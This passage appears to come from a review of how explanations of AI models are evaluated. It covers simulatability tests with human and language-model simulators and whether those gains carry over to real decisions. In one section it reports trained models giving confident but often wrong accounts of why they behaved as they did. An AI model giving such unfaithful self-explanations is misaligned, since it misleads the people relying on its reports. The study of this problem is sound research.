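The models in the study are now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. On general-knowledge questions, where people made the predictions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. On a task of choosing the better of two replies, where GPT-4 made the predictions, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer (a chain of thought) and a justification written afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).

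Precision was also almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found an explanation (about 0.02), although people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make the models' behaviour easier to predict.

### The case for automated simulators

Testing one explanation on ten new questions requires ten human judgements, or 30 if three people judge each question. Studies with people are therefore usually small. A language model can make thousands of predictions at low cost, so researchers can compare many explanation methods on many datasets.

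A language model is also easier to control than a human participant. It doesn't get tired, and it has no memory of earlier sessions unless researchers provide one. Researchers can therefore test the same model with and without an explanation, and practice cannot account for any gain. Other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly if the same version of the model is still available.

Results from a model used as the simulator are useful only if they carry over to people. In 2020, Hase and colleagues used a model as the simulator and checked this choice with two experiments on people. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between one person and another. On the reply-choice task, the values were 0.30 and 0.27, respectively.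 By this standard, GPT-4 could replace one of the human judges, but GPT-3.5 could not.

But Chen and colleagues' judges had passed a qualifying exam and followed rules for deciding whether an explanation logically implied an answer, so they were not predicting freely. A language model may apply such rules well and still be a poor substitute for someone trying to guess what a model will do.

### The same test for people and models

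In a more direct comparison, Hong and Roth (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, January 2026) asked 28 student volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer changed versions of yes-or-no questions. Participants first made these predictions after seeing the original question and GPT-4's answer to it, and later with GPT-4's explanation of that answer as well.

Each of the 50 original questions had seven changed versions. Three language models wrote one version each. The other four versions followed fixed recipes based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as being truthful and saying no more than necessary. One recipe changed a premise of the question ("If there were no king of France but a president instead, ..."). The others replaced a key term, strengthened or weakened a word such as "all", or added supporting facts.

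| Change to the question | People's accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Premise changed | 36% | 40% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "some" etc. changed | 82% | 84% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| **All questions** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

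The gain of 2 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Even with 100 predictions of each type in each phase, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points if the predictions were independent. Practice could also account for the gain, because participants always saw the explanations in the second phase and no group repeated the task without them. The explanations did make participants much more confident in their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

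Participants' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. Some succeeded by finding a fact in the explanation that also applied to the new question. One participant read about programmes that give eligible students free or cheaper lunches, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether American schools guarantee lunch. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

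Hong and Roth also gave the test to two language models, on a larger set of questions. With GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose by an average of about 30 points for the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, and about 17 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1.

Much of the difference from the human result comes from the scoring. People had to answer every question, but the simulators could decline, and declining counted as a wrong answer. When GPT-4 wrote both the chains of thought and the questions, the weaker simulator answered 57% of questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its accuracy on all questions rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the reported gain. Explanations mostly made the simulator answer more often, much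 as they made people more confident.

People improved most on questions with added facts, where the simulators improved least, although the human differences are too small to rank reliably. On the questions that both answered, the weaker simulator's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. The stronger simulator's matched about 57% of the time. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would match people's predictions half the time.

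These results are a reason not to use gains measured with automated simulators to estimate gains for people. The comparison would be fairer if the simulators had to answer every question, as the people did, and if more people took part.

### Which texts help a simulator?

Hong and Roth later compared several kinds of explanation, using only language models to make the predictions. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages did not answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

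Some explanations were self-generated rationales, in which the model explained its answer in its own words. Others were verbalized attributions, for which an attribution method found the most important sentence or word in the passage and a template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

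| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence plus its most important word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted the sentence did far better than a language model's more fluent version of the attribution. Chains of thought ranked first for all three models, and still did for Llama 3 when a different simulator, DeepSeek-R1, made the predictions.

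But most of the gain from a chain of thought came from information that helped predict any of the three models, such as facts about the passage, rather than from information specific to the model that wrote it. Llama 3's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, and its accuracy at predicting the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much.

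In one example, a chain of thought stated that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded. GPT-5-mini had predicted a date, but after reading the chain of thought, which in effect answered the second question, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Changing the question doesn't prevent leakage when both questions draw on the same facts. Researchers can detect this leakage by trying explanations from a different model, as Hong and Roth did.

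A language model can also put an attribution method's scores into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations of a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 120 explanations of the feature scores behind its forecasts for 60 different weeks. The same two models then acted as the readers, with no human participants, and made 2,730 judgements.

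| Task for the reader | Accuracy without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five explained examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

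Only the task about changed inputs is a simulation test in the usual sense. Lukassen and colleagues call the first task forward simulation, but it involves estimating how wrong the forecast was rather than predicting the forecast. None of the gains was significant, and the study was too small to rule out useful ones. For the task about changed inputs, the interval is compatible with an accuracy of about 47% to 73% with the text.

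The reader also had the feature scores in all these comparisons, so the text mostly repeated them. The texts are meant for people who cannot interpret such scores, so a language model that can read the numbers may gain nothing from a paraphrase that would help a homeowner. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models reproduced human conclusions about broad qualities of explanations but were worse at checking numbers, which these tasks require.

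The significant effect was harmful. For the last task, the researchers made the forecasts unreliable by changing the past consumption figures to values that made no sense for the season. The texts described the resulting feature scores as if nothing was wrong, and their readers noticed only half as many unreliable forecasts.

The evidence that the texts inflated confidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the second experiment, readers' average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the text. It also rose to 3.90 with a text about a different week, though that increase narrowly missed significance. In the other tests, the text had no significant effect on average confidence when readers already had the feature scores and other information.

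### Trained explanations with weak and strong simulators

An explanation can help one simulator and mislead another. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that language models showed on realistic prompts. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. A second language model, acting as investigator, tried different edits to the prompt. When it renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The original names had apparently led the model to expect a range.

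Experiments like this provide test questions with known answers. The simulator reads the conversation and predicts whether an edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted a "yes" as correct if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and a "no" if the change was at most 15 points. They left out edits with effects in between.

They then trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the agent's findings as examples. Five other language models, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, acted as simulators, predicting the effects of edits with and without the two models' explanations. Explanations written before training made no difference, while those written after training helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate.

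Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. A separate test supports this. Users described a dispute and gave their opinion about who was to blame, and the researchers checked whether that opinion had changed the model's verdict. After training, the smaller model cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of cases where it had not, so the model had learned to give that kind of explanation without learning when it was true. A strong simulator can often work out the right answer from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation can reduce its accuracy more than it reduces a weak simulator's.

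Karvonen and colleagues also note that Mayne and colleagues (2026) found self-explanations helpful for predicting how models classify structured tables. Such tasks have a few known features, while an open-ended prompt may contain dozens of possible causes of the model's response.

The same study tested three tools that examine a model's internal activity, two of which describe it in words or answer questions about it. None helped Opus 4.8 predict the effect of edits. Descriptions from one tool usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

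If the sign of an effect depends on the simulator, researchers need to know which simulator is most like the intended reader. Karvonen and colleagues had no human participants, so their results cannot show whether the trained explanations would help people or mislead them.

### Simulators that solve the task instead

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test of automated simulators. It re-examines ConSim, a test that some of the same researchers introduced in 2025 for concept-based explanations. These explanations describe a classifier's internal activity with concepts, usually shown as short lists of words. In ConSim, a language model studies 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, then predicts the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts. The classifier is right on half of the texts and wrong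 on the rest.

The new study largely reproduced ConSim's ranking of explanation methods. It then extended the test to word attributions and written rationales, using six datasets and four simulators. For three of the simulators, concept explanations raised accuracy by only about one to three points, and the other kinds of explanation helped even less. For Llama 3.1, the weakest simulator, most kinds of explanation lowered accuracy.

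The simulators also did well when they had almost nothing to go on. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples and no explanations, they scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the true label would score 50%. If a simulator matches all of the classifier's correct outputs and a share $e$ of its errors, then

$$0.5 + 0.5e = 0.7, \qquad e = 0.4$$

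So the simulators must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. One likely reason is that many of these texts are ambiguous or have a doubtful label, and both models classify them the same way.

Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves and paid little attention to the explanations. Several results fit this:

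- On a set of film reviews, simulators without examples gave the true label more than 90% of the time. They matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews, no better than chance.
- Predictions made with different kinds of prompt, with and without explanations, were the same 77% to 90% of the time.
- One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "scholarship" and "professor", which it marked as evidence against the class. Both methods scored 71.2% on that group of occupations.
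- Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the score.
- Explanations helped most on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is harder.

The gains could be small because the explanations contained little useful information or because the simulators ignored them, and these results don't establish which. People may take a similar shortcut, as in the study of chocolate reviews.

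ConSim's remedy was to hide the class names. The simulator sees labels such as "Class_0" and has to infer their meaning from the examples and explanations. To test whether hiding the names worked, Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless explanation whose only concepts were the class names, so that the explanation for the output "surgeon" was just the word "surgeon".

With the class names visible, this explanation changed the score by only 0.2 points. With the names hidden, its average score was 13.8 points higher than the score without explanations and 2.2 points higher than the best real method's. The explanation revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", so the simulator could solve the task as before. Hiding the names in the explanations too would not fully prevent this, because a phrase like "operating theatre" would still reveal the class.

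Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include extra cases in which the classifier is wrong, since these show whether the simulator is predicting the classifier or the truth.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the labels, and distrust any ranking in which it does well.
- Use several simulators, report each one separately, and favour the more capable ones.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their significance.
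- Use new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from what it already knows.

The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger simulator might be better at following the instruction to imitate the classifier, but it would also be better at solving the task directly and would probably have seen these well-known datasets in training. The study also had no human participants. Its recommendations make an automated score harder to inflate, but researchers still need to test people on the same items to find out whether the score predicts human performance.

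### Automating the editing measures

The studies above automate prediction, but none automates an editing task to test explanations. The closest is the agent in Karvonen and colleagues' study, which edits prompts and measures how the model's behaviour changes, but does so to discover explanations and produce test questions. The researchers did not compare how often edits succeeded for agents with and without explanations. They also barred the simulators from editing, since a simulator that can run an edit can observe the result instead of predicting it. Hong and Roth's January study reports a "label flip rate" of 35% to 53%, but this is how often changing a question changed the model's answer, with no explanation involved.

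Automating flip rate would require a language model to edit the same inputs with and without an explanation, under the same rules as people. The number of attempts would also need a strict limit, because people have time for only a few edits, whereas a program could try thousands and find a flip without any help from the explanation. Scoring only the first edit, before any feedback, would remove that advantage. The language model could still use its own knowledge of the task, so researchers would have to choose inputs on which that knowledge poorly predicts the explained model's output.

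## Do gains on these measures carry over to real decisions?

Most people use a model to help them make decisions, not to predict or change its output. A doctor wants the right diagnosis, and a fraud analyst wants to stop fraudulent purchases without turning away honest customers. Some researchers would therefore replace all three measures with a test of whether people make better decisions on their actual task when they are given explanations.

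Their first argument is that participants in a simulation or editing task have to think about the model, because every question is about it, whereas someone making a decision can skip the explanation. People tend to avoid mental effort, even in medical diagnosis. They could therefore learn a lot from an explanation when a researcher tells them to study it, yet get no help from it at work. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants missed an attention check hidden in the explanations. The researchers admit they hid it too well, but they also note that the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice in all of those trials. People may read explanations closely only when the AI disagrees with them.

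The second argument is that explanations have a purpose, and that a test should measure it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* puts this formally. Let $a$ be a person's decision, $s$ the true state of the world, such as whether a patient has a disease, and $u(a,s)$ the payoff. The value of an explanation is then

$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]_{\text{with explanation}} - \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]_{\text{without explanation}}$$

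If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the gain in accuracy, but the scoring can also penalize some mistakes more than others. The paper proves that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the output would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them. Explanations can help only by making up for people's limits in using information, so researchers need to watch people use the explanations.

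Whether explanations appear to help can depend on the payoffs assigned to decisions. Jesus and colleagues found that explanations significantly improved the accuracy of three professional fraud analysts, but their study used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest purchases and treated all errors as equally bad. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested the same analysts on real online purchases. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and calculated how much of the possible revenue wrong decisions would lose.

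| Information shown to analysts | Accuracy | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and the model's risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME explanation | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% |

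The researchers found no evidence that the explanations helped. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy but also the highest loss, because they approved more purchases and caught only 38.7% of the frauds, compared with 49.3% when they saw the score alone. Each row includes only about 75 frauds, so the study could have missed modest effects. Amarasinghe and colleagues also argue that results from simplified tasks, including forward simulation, do not generalize to real use. But the conclusion changed between two decision studies, and neither measured simulation accuracy.

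### The experiment with plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly compared a prediction task with a decision task. Both tasks used the same 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

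In the prediction task, participants saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. For half of the plates, the explanation consisted of four other plates that the AI classed as similar. For the other half, it was rule-based and listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. The researchers kept 183 of the 200 people they recruited.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, without seeing the true figure. Eighteen had no AI help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Again, each kind of explanation appeared with half of the plates.

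| | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction task** | | |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Same, when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
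| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People preferred and trusted examples more in the prediction task, and rules more in the decision task. But they overcame the AI's errors in the decision task more often with examples (p = .01). The researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

The reversal therefore concerns trust and preference. Simulation accuracy favoured neither kind of explanation, even though the two differed by 15 points in how well people coped with the AI's errors. This is evidence against using simulation accuracy to choose between explanations for this decision, but it comes from one pair of explanations in one setting.

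The prediction task was also a weak simulation test. It had no control group, so it could not show whether either explanation helped. Someone who ignored the explanations and answered from the true fat content would have matched the AI on 18 of 24 plates (75%), better than the participants' average. Participants also knew the true fat content, so they never had to discover that the AI was wrong, which was the hard part of the decision task.

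Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference. Participants found the rules more demanding than the examples, so those making decisions may have skipped the rules and accepted the AI's recommendation. A follow-up with 11 people fits this idea. They did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, and eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task.

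Explanations seemed to improve decisions overall. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation and 74% with explanations as well (p = .02 for the last increase). Accepting every recommendation would have given 75%. The p-value is too small because the test treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, as its degrees of freedom show.

### What a decision score mixes together

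Defenders of simulation tests can accept all this and reply that a decision score is hard to interpret. The score depends on what people understand about the model, but also on how much they trust the AI, how hard they try and how good they are at the task.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They knew that the AI was usually right about 76% of the time, so they could have scored far higher by trusting its answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI but did not improve their average accuracy.

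Decisions can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), but highlights on randomly chosen words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights reveal nothing about how the model works, so most of LIME's gain may have come from something else, such as closer reading.

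Baer and colleagues treat prediction as a minimum requirement, which is plausible when people need to understand the model to decide well. It is less convincing when an explanation teaches people about the task, as the descriptions of fake reviews did in Qu and colleagues' study. Those readers could get better at spotting fakes without getting better at predicting any model's output.

Being able to predict a model's output is not enough to know how to act on it. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, point out that people might predict a simple model from its parameters without knowing its purpose or what its features mean. Their example is a model that detects students "gaming" a tutoring system, with inputs labelled only v01 to v24. Someone could match the patterns correctly and still not know what to do about a student the model flags.

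### Studies that measured prediction and decisions

In the largest direct comparison, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to guess what price a model would predict for an apartment, then showed them its prediction and asked for their own estimate. The model was more accurate than people on ordinary apartments, so following it closely would have helped. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at simulating the model, but they followed it no more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose formula was hidden (p = .5).

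The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who could see a formula, with either two or eight features, corrected this price less than people who could not. Both findings held when they repeated the experiment. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared. This supports the argument about attention, since people had probably been too absorbed in the formula to notice the odd apartment.

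Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people both kinds of task. In the first part, participants identified birds in 12 photographs, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of them. Depending on their group, participants saw no explanation, highlighted parts of the photograph, two similar photographs from the training data, or two such photographs with highlights.

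| Explanation | Final accuracy | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The groups that saw similar photographs accepted more good advice than the group that saw highlights, but they were more likely than the group without explanations to change a right answer to a wrong one.

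In the second part, participants predicted what the AI would suggest for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had suggested, people who saw those photographs predicted the suggestion better than people who saw highlights, by 33.6 points (± 21.0). So the explanations that best helped people predict a wrong suggestion also made people more likely to accept one.

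Leakage may be a simple reason. If both similar photographs show a tern, the AI probably answered "tern", and the photographs also make that answer look convincing. Casolin and colleagues concede that their participants may have worked out what the AI was predicting without knowing why.

The measures agreed better in part of Nofshin and colleagues' study of invented aliens. One group judged whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait, much as a bank employee might check a loan model for illegal use of gender. "Faithful" explanations, which described the function's behaviour around each alien as accurately as possible, worked better than all three alternatives. They also did best in forward simulation, though only one of the differences was clear, but "robust" explanations did best in counterfactual simulation.

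A researcher choosing an explanation for the compliance check would therefore have picked the right one using forward simulation and the wrong one using counterfactual simulation. But the groups were very small, and the three tasks used different mathematical functions to produce the outputs, so the functions rather than the tasks may have changed the ranking.

A pilot with 33 people in *Keeping Parts Honest* gave another mixed result. Participants chose the explanation they thought belonged to a bird's true species, and their choices matched the model's prediction most often with the paper's own method (51.5%, against 38.4% for Grad-CAM). They were best at judging whether a prediction was right with Grad-CAM (64.6%, against 53.4% for the paper's method). These scores compare different models as well as different explanations. The first score also doesn't measure deliberate prediction of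 the model, since participants were trying to identify the bird.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested whether heat maps helped people choose the better model and predict outputs on changed inputs. The maps did not significantly improve performance on either task, even when the researchers designed them to point to the answer. Participants did describe the models more accurately with the maps, so they had learned something that neither test detected.

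These comparisons use group averages. Researchers would need many more than four predictions per person to find out whether the people who predict best also make the best decisions.

### Which uses the measures resemble

Lukassen and colleagues treat usefulness as several qualities, each needing its own test. On that view, a measure should be judged by how closely it resembles a particular use.

Among real tasks, the one most like simulating a model is anticipating its errors. Hong and Roth argue that predicting a model is related to knowing when it is likely to be correct and where its limits lie. Predicting the model matters most before people see the output, for example when a manager decides which insurance claims to send to an automatic system. The manager must predict the system's answer and know enough about claims to tell whether it would be wrong. A doctor who can already see the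 output only needs to judge it.

Researchers have tested parts of this link. Folke and colleagues' heat maps helped people predict a network's errors, but the study didn't require them to act on their predictions. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people classified items with or without an AI helper. Their accuracy averaged 78.0% alone and 79.0% with the AI's answers, but 82.5% when the AI also gave its confidence and 81.5% when it also described its own strengths and weaknesses. Only the last two scores were significantly better than working alone. Knowing when a model is likely to fail can therefore improve decisions, though these explanations gave people that knowledge directly, without requiring them to simulate the model.

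The editing task behind flip rate resembles contesting a decision or seeking a better one, as when a rejected loan applicant asks what would have to change. Nofshin and colleagues use this example to motivate counterfactual simulation, but an editing task is closer to the problem because applicants must find the change themselves. However, an applicant has to change real circumstances, usually without live feedback, and someone who contests a decision may need to show that it was wrong, not just that different facts would have reversed it. These studies have not tested how well the editing task matches either use.

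The other use is probing a model for weaknesses. The editing task can then be almost the same as the real job, as it was for the workers Fu and colleagues paid to fool a classifier. It is a separate question whether a flip helps someone judge a particular output. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), people changed which parts of an image a model attended to, watched whether its answer changed, and judged whether the original answer was right.

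When the model was wrong and kept its answer, people judged correctly 52.55% of the time. That rose to 62.11% when it switched to another wrong answer and 65.43% when it switched to the right one. People apparently took a change as a warning, which helped when the model changed a wrong answer but not when it kept one. As the paper's title states, letting people redirect the model's attention did not always improve the accuracy of people and model together. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing editing and decisions together, but people did not edit the image itself, and they were not scored on how well they could flip the model's answers.

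Confidence drop suits someone who wants to know what a model is sensitive to. If changing an applicant's postcode lowers the probability of a loan from 90% to 80%, an auditor may care even though the decision stays the same. This match is supported by reasoning rather than experiments. Nofshin and colleagues' compliance check is a similar use, but participants worked from explanations and made no edits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* includes an audit to decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Descriptions of five internal features raised accuracy by 4 points, but a language model, not a person, made the judgements, and it made no edits either. To test the match, researchers could measure the confidence drop as auditors edit inputs, then ask the auditors which features the model uses.
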